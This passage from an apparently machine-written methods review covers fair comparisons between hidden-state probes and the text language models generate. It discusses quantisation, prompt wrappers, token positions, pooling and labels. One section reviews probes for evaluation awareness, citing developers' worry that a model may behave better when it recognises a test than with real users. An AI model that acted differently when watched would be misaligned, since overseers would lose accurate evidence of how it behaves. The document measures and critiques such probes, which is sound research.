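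Anyone comparing probes across model sizes should stay within one model family, tune the regularisation separately at each size, and plot the scores at several training-set sizes to show whether they have levelled off. Projecting to a common width and running a control task at each size will show whether capacity explains any remaining difference. The control probe needs the same regularisation as the real one. Without regularisation, it could fit shuffled labels for 1,200 items almost perfectly at both widths, so the control would show no difference between them.

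### Economic statistics from 1 to 70 billion parameters

Buckmann and colleagues compared probes with generated text in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used economic and financial statistics for 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US listed firms, and regions of the EU, the UK and Germany. A typical prompt was "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was".

For the text result, the model completed the sentence and a program extracted the number. The probe was a ridge regression (a regularised linear regression) fitted to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Whole US states were kept out of its training data, so the probe couldn't do well on a Californian county just by learning from other counties nearby in California.

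They scored both methods by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the places or firms in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is unrelated. This suits the comparison because it depends only on order, so a few wild numbers in the text can't dominate the result. Some of the results for their main model, Llama 3 8B, were:

| Statistic | Text | Probe |
|---|---|---|
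| Population (counties) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate (counties) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Price-to-book ratio (firms) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Total assets (firms) | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue (counties) | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people (counties) | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The probe had no advantage on common statistics such as population, which the model could often recall exactly for large counties. On rarer statistics, the model's written answers clustered on a few values, and the probe usually did much better.

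The researchers then compared four models using the county and firm data. The probe's average lead in rank correlation was 0.16 in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and larger in Llama 3.2 1B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. The probes read the last layer of each model, and only the Phi-3-mini probe used a projection, which reduced that layer's output to 25 dimensions.

The 70B result, however, comes from two versions of the model. The full version was too big for the researchers' hardware, so they took the hidden states from a heavily quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer than 3 bits on average instead of 16. The text came from an unquantised copy on Replicate, a hosting service.

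This mismatch probably makes the gap look too small. If compression changes the probe's score at all, it should lower it by making the hidden states less precise, so a probe on the full model would probably score higher and widen the gap with the same text. Taking the text from the compressed copy would probably widen the gap too, because compression tends to make written answers worse.

The size of the effect is less clear. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports that the original models separated true statements from false ones best, but that probes on quantised models still reached nearly perfect accuracy in the upper layers. That was an easier task than ranking 3,142 counties by overdue mortgages, so compression may have reduced performance more in Buckmann and colleagues' study.

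The conclusion that the probe beats the text at 70B therefore probably holds, unless the hosting service changed the prompt in a way that lowered the text's score. The finding that the probe's lead is the same at 8B and 70B is much less reliable. If compression lowered the probe's score by 5 points, the real lead at 70B would be 21 points, which is larger than the lead at 8B. Generating the text from the quantised copy as well would have given a matched comparison without larger hardware.

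To test whether reasoning closes the gap between text and probe, Buckmann and colleagues also compared text from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a probe on Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from. The probe was more accurate on most statistics, although QwQ wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer. But QwQ has different weights, and they didn't probe its hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show how much more information those states contain than its text. Even the comparison with Qwen 2.5's own text took the hidden states from a 4-bit copy of the model and the text from a hosted copy.

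The best evidence for the paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", comes from Llama 3 8B, where the hidden states and generated text came from the same unquantised model. The probe's main remaining advantage was that it trained on true values for about 80% of the items. When trained on only 25 labelled items, the probe still beat the generated text on most statistics, by 5 points on average.

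The researchers also trained a small neural network on the hidden states to predict a statistic without using any of its true values. The labels were the model's own written answers for that statistic and true values for the other statistics. The network beat the written answers by 7.2 points on average, which is harder to explain by the labels alone. When trained only on the true values for other statistics, the network usually did worse than the written answers.

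### Rounding and batch size

Two runs of the same weights can also differ slightly. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor may change the order when it handles 16 prompts at once instead of 4, so the hidden states depend slightly on the batch size as well as the number format.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how this affects probes. He trained 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam, then tested each one on hidden states from runs with other batch sizes and number formats. The formats were 32-bit, fp16 and bf16. The last two are both 16-bit, but bf16 rounds more coarsely.

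| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed between runs |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% |
| 20th generated token, all items | 2.8% |
| 20th generated token, runs that had matching text | 0.15% |
| 20th generated token, runs that had different text | 12.9% |

Accuracy at the prompt changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. Many more verdicts changed after 20 generated tokens, but almost entirely because the model had written different text and the probe was applied to that text.

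Generated answers were less stable than probe verdicts. When Khatri changed only the batch size in bf16, 2.1% of the model's first generated tokens changed, compared with 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt. By the 20th token, the two runs had different tokens in a quarter of cases. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied, so a tiny change can switch which one it picks and affect every later token.

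At the 20th token, most of the changed verdicts cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. A researcher who wants to find the items on which a probe and a written answer disagree should take the hidden states and the text from the same run, because otherwise rounding differences will cause some of the disagreements.

Small differences are harmless only if the number format can hold the model's activations. With Gemma-3-4B in fp16, some activations exceeded the format's largest value, and Khatri had to discard every result from that combination. He varied the number format but did not test quantised weights, so his findings may not apply to compressed copies like the one Buckmann and colleagues used.

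We also can't assume that a change of precision is always this mild. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their model at a different precision from the one used to train the probe, AUC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. That is as large as many reported probe-generation gaps, so the precision, batch size and software are worth recording on both sides.

### Probing a second model that reads the text

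A researcher who can't access the hidden states of the model that wrote a text can give the text to a second model and probe that one instead. Rathmayr and colleagues chose this approach to build a detector that works for any generator. Their second model, which they call an observer, reads the source passages, the question and the finished response. The probe then averages the observer's hidden states over the response and estimates whether the response contains an unsupported claim.

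A single probe on an observer model detected unsupported claims well, with an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer, over responses from six generators, including GPT-4. But this isn't evidence that GPT-4's own hidden states represented its claims as unsupported. If a passage gives a date as 1987 and the response gives 1978, any competent model that reads both can detect the mistake, and its hidden states will probably reflect it whether or not the generator's did.

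The probe also picks up other features of the text. Response length alone gave an AUC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best probe's AUC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. Which model wrote the response may matter more. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 56%, so a probe that only distinguished their styles would score above chance. Scoring each generator separately and averaging gave an AUC of 0.857.

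We can still use this setup for a matched comparison if the claim is about the observer. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer directly whether the response contained anything unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the observer's score. The AUCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, each at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. They tried only one prompt, without tuning it, and one observer scored below chance, so they treat the prompted scores as a lower bound.

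Learning what the generator's own hidden states add would require probing those as well. This is possible for four of the six generators, whose weights are public. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) explains that we can reconstruct a generator's hidden states afterwards by feeding the prompt and response back through the same model. The reconstructed states match the originals, apart from rounding, as long as the weights and every token, including any system prompt, are the same.

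Rathmayr and colleagues' results provide a baseline for this test, although they did not run it. The probe on their largest observer had an AUC of 0.916 on responses by Llama-2-13B-chat. A probe on Llama 2's own states would have to exceed that before we could conclude that those states contain information unavailable to an outside model. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, since the observer is a newer model and may process the text better. A fairer test would train one probe on the observer's states and another on both models' states combined, then check whether adding Llama 2's states improves the predictions.

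### When the model of interest is closed

If the claim is about what a model encodes, the simplest solution is to run both sides of the comparison on a strong open model. The researcher can report the closed model's written answers in a separate column, without subtracting either model's results from the other's. The result then applies to the open model, and readers can judge how far it might carry over to the closed one.

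Wu and Wei fitted their formulas to the smaller models in a family and extrapolated to the next larger one, predicting its probe error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The formulas' constants differ between families, so applying them to a model requires its size and results from smaller members of its family. We often have neither for a closed model. The formulas also predict only the probe's error, not the gap between probe and text.

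If the goal is to catch mistakes in the closed model's output, an observer probe is a reasonable choice, and the comparison then ranks monitors. The observer model should also answer the same question when prompted, to show whether the probe was worth training.

Outsiders testing whether a closed model has knowledge it fails to express can study only its outputs. They can vary the prompt, allow reasoning, draw many samples, or use token probabilities where the provider returns them. Calderon and colleagues worked this way with GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. Such tests can show that a model answers correctly under one condition and not another, but they can't show what a probe would find. Someone with access to the weights, usually the developer, would have to run the probe and the prompts on the same version of the model.

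## Using the same prompt and the same token position

A model produces different hidden states for different input text, so a matched comparison needs the same task text, instructions, chat template and worked examples for the probe and the generation. The probe must also take as input the hidden state from which the model produces its answer.

### Two prompts that only look equivalent

Suppose we want to test whether a model knows the capital of Peru. A researcher might give the probe a bare statement but ask the model a question:

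| | Prompt for the probe | Prompt for the written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | "Lima is the capital of Peru." | "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" |
| Instruction | None | Answer YES or NO |
| Chat template | None | Marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins |
| Last token | The full stop | A line break after the marker that opens the model's turn |
| Likely next text | Another sentence about Lima | YES or NO |

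Both prompts concern the same fact, but at the full stop nobody has asked the model anything. If the probe gets 80% of such items right and the written answers get 65%, the 15-point gap could come from reading hidden states or from any of the differences in the table. Training and testing a second probe on the question prompt would separate the effect of reading hidden states from the effect of changing the prompt. If that probe scored 70%, reading hidden states would account for 5 points and the change of prompt for 10.

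Worked examples cause the same problem. If three solved questions come before the item when the model answers, they also have to come before it when the probe reads the hidden state.

### One task in 36 wrappers

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much a probe result can depend on wording alone. It studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers worry that a model might behave better when it recognises a test than it does with real users.

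To build the usual probe for evaluation awareness, researchers run the model on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average hidden state from the other. They use this direction to score a separate set of prompts, some from tests and some from real users, and compute the AUC at every layer. The reported score is the largest distance between AUC and 0.5 at any layer, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect.

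Nothing in this method fixes how a prompt should announce a test. Noël wrote six announcements and six descriptions of ordinary use and combined them in every possible way, which gives 36 pairs, each counted as one wrapper. The task text inside them was identical to the byte. Each wrapper then produced a score for four Qwen2.5 models, always on the same 400 prompts. These three wrappers share one announcement, that human supervisors are watching a trial:

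| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the live job wrapper would report that evaluation awareness increases with model size, while one who used the private chat wrapper would report that it decreases. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation with model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and it was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

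Correlations over four models can vary widely by chance, so Noël also fitted each wrapper's trend on two separate halves of the scoring prompts. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for halving the data, which suggests that the trends are mostly repeatable properties of the wrappers. Two more model families, Qwen3 (six sizes) and OLMo-2 (four sizes), also gave correlations of both signs, though most were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

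The directions also differed between wrappers. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Across ten models, two directions from the same wrapper but different items had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wrappers had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0, so directions from different wrappers are still related, but only 27% of the variation in direction was common to all the wrappers.

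### How many wrappers make a ranking reliable

Noël then found that differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Much of the rest came from interactions between model and wrapper, meaning that the ranking of the models depended on the wrapper.

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, turns such figures into a reliability, which is 1 if repeating the study with new wrappers and items would always give the same ranking of models. The formula is

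reliability = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/(kn))

- k is the number of wrappers and n is the number of item blocks, which are separate sets of items.
- σ²m is the variance between models after averaging over all possible wrappers and items.
- σ²mw is the variance from models responding differently to different wrappers.
- σ²mi is the variance from models responding differently to different items.
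- σ²res is the remaining variance.

A wrapper that raises every model's score equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

We can recover the approximate relative sizes of these terms from the published results. Set σ²m to 1. With one wrapper and unlimited items, reliability is 0.021, so 1/(1 + σ²mw) = 0.021 and σ²mw is about 46.6. Noël puts this at 13.4 times σ²mi, which makes σ²mi about 3.5. One wrapper with one item block has a reliability of 0.018, which leaves about 4.5 for σ²res. For nine wrappers and four blocks, the formula then gives

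1 / (1 + 46.6/9 + 3.5/4 + 4.5/36) = 1/7.18 ≈ 0.14

The same calculation fills in the other cases:

| Wrappers | One item block | Four item blocks | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1 |

With one wrapper, even unlimited items would barely raise reliability. Noël reports a ceiling of 0.541 for unlimited wrappers. The rounded figures above come close to that ceiling only with four item blocks, as in the study's design, so 0.541 is a limit for that design rather than for the method. With enough wrappers, about 14 blocks would bring reliability to the conventional standard of 0.80.

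The row for 36 wrappers slightly overstates reliability, because the formula assumes the wrappers are independent and Noël's 36 reuse the same twelve texts. Correcting for this reduces the reliability of the full design to 0.257.

Noël also suggests that about nine wrappers would be enough to reach 0.80. This seems to contradict the table, but it assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores do. The four models' published scores had a spread of 0.102, while their averages over the 36 wrappers had a spread of 0.023. The published spread is 4.4 times as large, so the variance is about 20 times as large. If we set σ²m to 20 and keep the other terms the same, nine wrappers and four blocks give 20/26.2, or 0.76, which is close to the 0.80 standard.

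But each published score came from a single prompt design, so the spread of 0.102 includes the wrapper effects that the formula is supposed to separate out. Nine is therefore best treated as a minimum. On OLMo-2, where the models really did differ more, Noël's measured variances gave a requirement of ten. A stricter calculation for Qwen2.5, which treats the two halves of each wrapper separately, gave a requirement of 56 different test announcements.

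Details other than wording also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis code that all fit the same published description. They differed in choices such as whether to skip blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. In one case, changing only the line-break encoding reversed the sign of a main result.

### What the scoring prompts reward

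The prompts used for scoring have their own problem. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so the two kinds are easy to tell apart without any idea of what a test is. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, and it separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write" and "message" to a user. (The classifier trained on labels from this set and the directions did not, so we can't conclude that it beats them.)

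Noël also checked how well a meaningless direction would score, using prompts that Archit Manek had released with another 2026 study of evaluation awareness and size. Noël followed Manek's procedure but randomly chose which prompt in each pair to label as the test. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The direction found with the correct labels clearly outscored the meaningless ones in one of the four models when the instructions were in the system prompt, and in two other models when they were in the user's message.

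### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rises with model size, the best-known claim about size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues built directions for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and scored them on the same 400 prompts that Noël later used.

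Noël could correct this result only for the inflation expected from picking the best layer. This correction reduced the correlation with size from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël has not tested the trend with meaningless directions or other wrappers, because that would require running all 15 models again.

Two details in the original study suggest that such a test could matter. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the default template gave a much higher score than the other two. They also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high. They linked this to reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions in training. Noël found that small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 wrappers, so the choice of prompt could have produced the same pattern.

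Noël's study is limited by having a single author and by drawing its main figures from four models in one family. Deliberately writing six varied announcements for the wrappers may also produce more variation than researchers normally introduce. Noël replies that the correlations in both published studies fall within the range of the 36 wrappers. This shows that the range includes current practice, but not that current practice varies as widely. The reliability of a single wrapper was also higher on other models, at 0.067 on Qwen3 and 0.263 on OLMo-2, though still far below 0.80.

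The results also apply most directly to probes built on one set of prompts and scored on another. A probe trained and tested in the same wrapper is less likely to fail in this way, but its score still applies only to that wrapper. The study doesn't show whether models can recognise a test, but it gives strong evidence that a ranking of models from one wrapper is nearly useless, at least for this kind of probe.

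### Separating format from tone

To find which part of a prompt's wording changes the result, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the purpose of prompts from their format in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and casual user requests, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: user requests that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test, used as casual test prompts. The original benchmark questions and user requests were also matched in length.

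One probe trained on the usual two groups, and another trained on all four:

| Prompts | Flagged as tests by the usual probe | Flagged by the probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Tone made almost no difference, since the probe still flagged almost no user requests after they were rewritten in formal academic language with the same structure.

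It is less clear that the probe trained on all four groups learned to detect testing itself. Every user request came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, and every test prompt came from somewhere else, so the probe could have done well by distinguishing the sources. Evaluating it on a benchmark and a collection of chats that were both left out of training would be a better check.

If a probe is trained on one format and compared with written answers the model gives in another, a poor probe score may mean only that the format changed.

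### The token where the answer starts

A single prompt produces many hidden states. Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens and the model replies "YES", which becomes token 51. The model computed the probabilities of YES and NO from the hidden state at token 50, so that is the matched position for a probe.

The hidden state at token 51 already encodes the written answer. If the model is right on 85% of items, a probe there could score 85% just by recovering the YES or NO. A probe trained to predict the model's answer would score 100% there, but only by recovering an answer the model had already written.

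The position where a probe scores highest may not be the one that matches the generation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes that distinguish short-term from long-term choices. They were about 93% accurate when reading the line break at the end of the chat template, which is the same in every prompt, and 99.2% accurate when reading the last token of the choice text. The last token is a sensible place to study how the model represents the choice, but the 93% figure is the relevant one for comparison with the model's reply, because the reply begins from the line break.

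Nearby token positions sometimes produce nearly the same result. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes at three tokens around the end of the user's turn gave essentially the same direction. Averaging over the task text worked visibly worse in Gemma-3-27B.

### Averaging over a response

When the quantity of interest belongs to a whole response, such as whether it contains a false claim, a probe has to combine many tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of doing this. One is to use only the last token. Another, mean pooling, averages the scores of all tokens. For a linear probe this is the same as scoring the average hidden state, because

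average of (w·h + b) = w·(average of h) + b

(The two can differ if the sigmoid comes before the averaging.) Attention pooling trains a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts.

Maximum pooling is also common. In one version, the researcher scores every token and keeps the highest score. In another, the researcher takes the largest value of each hidden-state entry across tokens, so the resulting vector can combine entries from different tokens.

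Response length can affect the score, depending on how token scores are pooled. If one token in a response scores 8 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.8 in a 10-token response and 0.1 in an 80-token one. The maximum is 8 in both, but with maximum pooling, longer responses have more tokens that could produce a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, 10 tokens would produce a false alarm about 10% of the time, and 80 tokens about 55% of the time.

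No pooling rule is best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for probes of environmental content, and entry-by-entry maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), maximum pooling was worse than the last token in every case. Mean pooling raised the AUC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but this was not statistically significant. However, those directions were fitted at the last token and then applied to every token, so the comparison favours the last token.

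Researchers should choose a pooling rule on training data, use the same rule in training and testing, and check how well response length alone predicts the label.

### Before and after the model reasons

Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, so a probe at the end of the prompt may be a thousand tokens away from the final answer. If the model's answer is correct and the probe's is not, the model may simply have worked out the answer in between. The matched probe position for a final answer is the last token before it, after the reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt should be compared with an answer the model gives without reasoning.

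Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tried probes at ten points in the reasoning and response of nine open models as they rated the novelty of research ideas on a five-point scale. Experts had supplied the correct ratings. The researchers concluded that the judgment forms during the reasoning and is easiest to read when the reasoning ends. The probe's score, averaged over the nine models, was 22.3% at the last reasoning token and 18.2% at the last response token.

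But the evidence for this is weak. The score is macro F1, which measures success on each of the five ratings and averages the results. Guessing at random, in proportion to how common each rating is, would score about 20%. The end of the reasoning was the best of the ten points in only five of the nine models. With scores so near chance, the differences between positions could be mostly noise.

### Text the model wrote and text it was given

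Researchers often train probes on statements they wrote themselves, but make claims about what the model says in its own words. A model may process these two kinds of text differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of chat models' next-token probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. They gave each of five models the answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

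G. and Lindsey also found a difference in hidden states. They kept the model and chat format the same but replaced the model's side of a conversation with text from a small Qwen model. The hidden-state directions that tracked entropy and surprise were nearly at right angles to those for the model's own text. They didn't test truth or deception, so we can't assume that probes for those would fail, but the result is a good reason to check.

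Some probes do get worse. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe and then tried it on harder statements. The best average accuracies at any of five layers were:

| Statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's original statements | 83% | 71% |
| Similar statements, with false endings that the model rates as likely | 77% | 65% |
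| The model's own answers to trivia questions | 59% | 58% |

The probes in the last row were trained on the model's own answers, so a change of author between training and testing can't explain their low accuracy. The choice of questions probably contributed. Servedio and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right about half the time, which are the cases where it was least certain. Trivia questions also cover more varied facts than the original templates. The drop from 83% to 59% is therefore too large to attribute to authorship alone, but it shows how poorly results on simple supplied statements can predict results on a model's real mistakes.

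The type of error often changes along with the author. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* compares errors that Llama-2-13B made with errors that the researchers created. Probes trained on the created errors did poorly on the model's own. In two of the three tasks, the researchers created errors by keeping a human-written response and changing the source facts so that the two no longer matched. Testing these probes on the model's own errors therefore changed both the author and the kinds of mistakes. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many datasets for detecting such errors, also cautions that performance on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones.

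Hidden states should come from the model's own response if the claim is about what the model encodes as it answers. Supplied text is fine if both the probe and the output measure are applied to it. For example, Gekhman and colleagues used the probe and the output scores to rank the same candidate answers.

### A procedure for matching prompts and positions

The simplest way to prevent these mismatches is to prepare the prompts once and have both methods read them from the same file.

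1. **Write several wrappers.** Ten is a reasonable starting point for ranking models, given Noël's estimates, though it may be too few. The wrappers should differ in format as well as wording, and every item should appear in every wrapper.
2. **Freeze the prompts as tokens.** Apply the chat template, convert the result to token numbers, and save those. Two files that look the same on screen can still differ in line breaks or in the marker at the start of the text. If the comparison covers several models, each needs its own template and its own saved file.
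3. **Generate first, then read the hidden states.** In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), the researchers recover the states by feeding the prompt and response back through the model in one pass. If the prompt has P tokens and the software counts from zero, the state that produces the first response token is at position P − 1.
4. **Check the position.** With greedy decoding, the most probable next token at the chosen position should be the token that the model actually wrote. An error of one position will usually show up here.
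5. **Test the probe on wrappers it has not seen.** Train it on all wrappers but one, test it on the remaining one, and rotate. The items in the test should also be new to the probe. A large drop compared with familiar wrappers means that the probe has partly learned the wording.
6. **Report both scores for every wrapper.** An average alone would hide the variation that Noël found.

In an invented example with four wrappers, the final report might contain this table:

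| Wrapper | Probe AUC | Logit-margin AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Exam question | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Chat message | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Request from an app | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

The average gap is 0.03. Testing only the plain question would have given a gap of 0.08, and testing only the chat message would have made the output look slightly better than the probe. The probe's AUC varies by 0.03 across the wrappers and the logit margin's by 0.07, so most of the change in the gap comes from the output. A wrapper can also move the point at which the model switches from NO to YES, which would change its written answers even if the AUC stayed the same.

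## Measuring the same target

Two scores from the same model, prompt and token are not comparable if the researcher graded them against different labels. Researchers often confuse four kinds of label: whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, what the model will answer, and what a human labeller would say.

### Four labels for one question

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra. Suppose that a hurried labeller believes it is Sydney, and that a model answers Melbourne, which was the seat of government until 1927. A researcher who turns each city into a statement could label the statements in several ways:

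| Target | "Canberra is the capital" | "Sydney is the capital" | "Melbourne is the capital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What the labeller would say | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What the model will answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | One label for the whole question: 0 | | |

With enough items like this one, a probe trained on the first row would learn to separate true statements from false ones. Trained on the labeller's row, it would learn popular beliefs, including popular mistakes. Trained on the third row, it would learn to predict the reply, whether or not the reply is right. A probe trained on the last row could do well just by learning which questions are hard for the model, without representing Canberra.

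The first three rows are identical on easy questions, so separating the targets requires items on which the labels differ. For the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with likely-sounding but false answers. The post concludes that 94.6% of the probes that transferred well to other datasets measure something more than how likely a statement is. Many of them still did worse on TruthfulQA than prompting the model.

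One commenter on the post objected that some of TruthfulQA's labels are out of date and that others take a side on questions where people disagree. Another, who worked on the paper behind five of the post's datasets, prefers negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China." The truth of these statements has a correlation of −0.63 with the probability Llama-2-70B gives them, so a probe that tracked likelihood would do badly. Mishajw replied that this separates truth from likelihood but not from what humans think. Separating truth from human opinion would require questions that typical labellers get wrong and a better source gets right.

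### Recognising an answer and producing one

A probe usually has to recognise a true statement, while the model has to produce an answer. Recognition is easier to pass by luck. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers in a quiz and guesses the rest:

| Test | Chance level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, with half the statements true | 50% | 70% |
| Choice of four options | 25% | 55% |
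| Open answer | Near 0% | About 40% |

If a probe with the same knowledge as the model were scored on true-or-false statements and the model were scored on open answers, the probe would appear to win by 30 points. Chance accuracy can also be higher than 50%. If three of every four statements are false, a probe that labels everything false scores 75%.

We can correct for guessing with

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

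which brings the first two rows back to 40%. But the formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, and knew nothing else, would score 50% on the second test. Its corrected score would be 33%, although it doesn't know a single answer.

It is safer to give both sides the same task. There are a few ways to do this:

- **A shared candidate set.** Both sides get the same four cities. The probe picks the one whose statement it scores highest, and the model picks the one to which it gives the highest probability. Chance is 25% for both.
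- **Forced choice.** The probe classifies "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true or false from the hidden state at which the model answers YES or NO to the same claim. Chance is 50% for both, provided that half of the claims are true.
- **Ranking.** Both sides score every candidate, and the researcher counts how often a correct answer outranks an incorrect one, as with K in *Inside-Out*.

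The source of the wrong candidates still matters. If the researcher samples them from the model, they will mostly be answers the model gives a fairly high probability, but the researcher includes the correct answer even if its probability is low. This puts output probabilities, but not the probe, at a disadvantage.

All three designs test recognition on both sides, so they can't show what the model would write if it weren't given options. To support a claim about what the model produces, the probe should choose among answers the model wrote itself.

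### Asking for a judgement or measuring a probability

We can measure a model's preference between options in more than one way. To test whether a model has learned English verb agreement, we could give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or we could quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to understand a question about language and report on its own predictions.

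Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They used one direct measurement and three styles of prompt on four tasks:

| Task | Direct measurement | Prompted version |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Probability of a sentence's actual last word | Ask what word comes next |
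| Word comparison | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | Ask which of the two is more likely |
| Sentence judgement | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Ask about each sentence separately: is it good English, Yes or No? |
| Sentence comparison | The same as for sentence judgement | Show both sentences and ask which is better, 1 or 2 |

The direct measurement nearly always did best. Exceptions included the two davinci models from OpenAI, which did relatively well on word comparison when prompted. The scores from the two methods correlated less as the task or prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure when prompted can't establish that it lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They suggest treating the model's string probabilities as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance,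 a distinction linguists have long made for people.

Part of the difference on sentence judgement comes from the scoring, though. The direct method only had to rank the grammatical sentence above the ungrammatical one. Under prompting, the model had to answer Yes to one and No to the other, so a model that always leaned towards Yes would score 50% however well it ranked them. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences together, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance, which fits this explanation. (Seeing the two sentences side by side may also make the task easier.)

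Their study used only three prompts, all without worked examples, and only older, non-chat models. Later results on factual questions are mixed. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of score to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. For the base version of Mistral-7B, P(True) had an AUC of 0.57, while the lowest probability of any token in the answer had an AUC of 0.85. For the instruction-tuned version, the best AUCs were 0.74 for P(True) and 0.75 for token probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, which tested only instruction-tuned models, P(True) was the best output score every time. Since neither method is reliably better, a fair comparison with a probe needs both.

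### Do syntax probes predict grammatical choices?

Agreement between a probe and a model's behaviour is hard to interpret when the two tests have different targets. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters to see whether models whose hidden states reveal more about sentence structure also make better grammatical choices.

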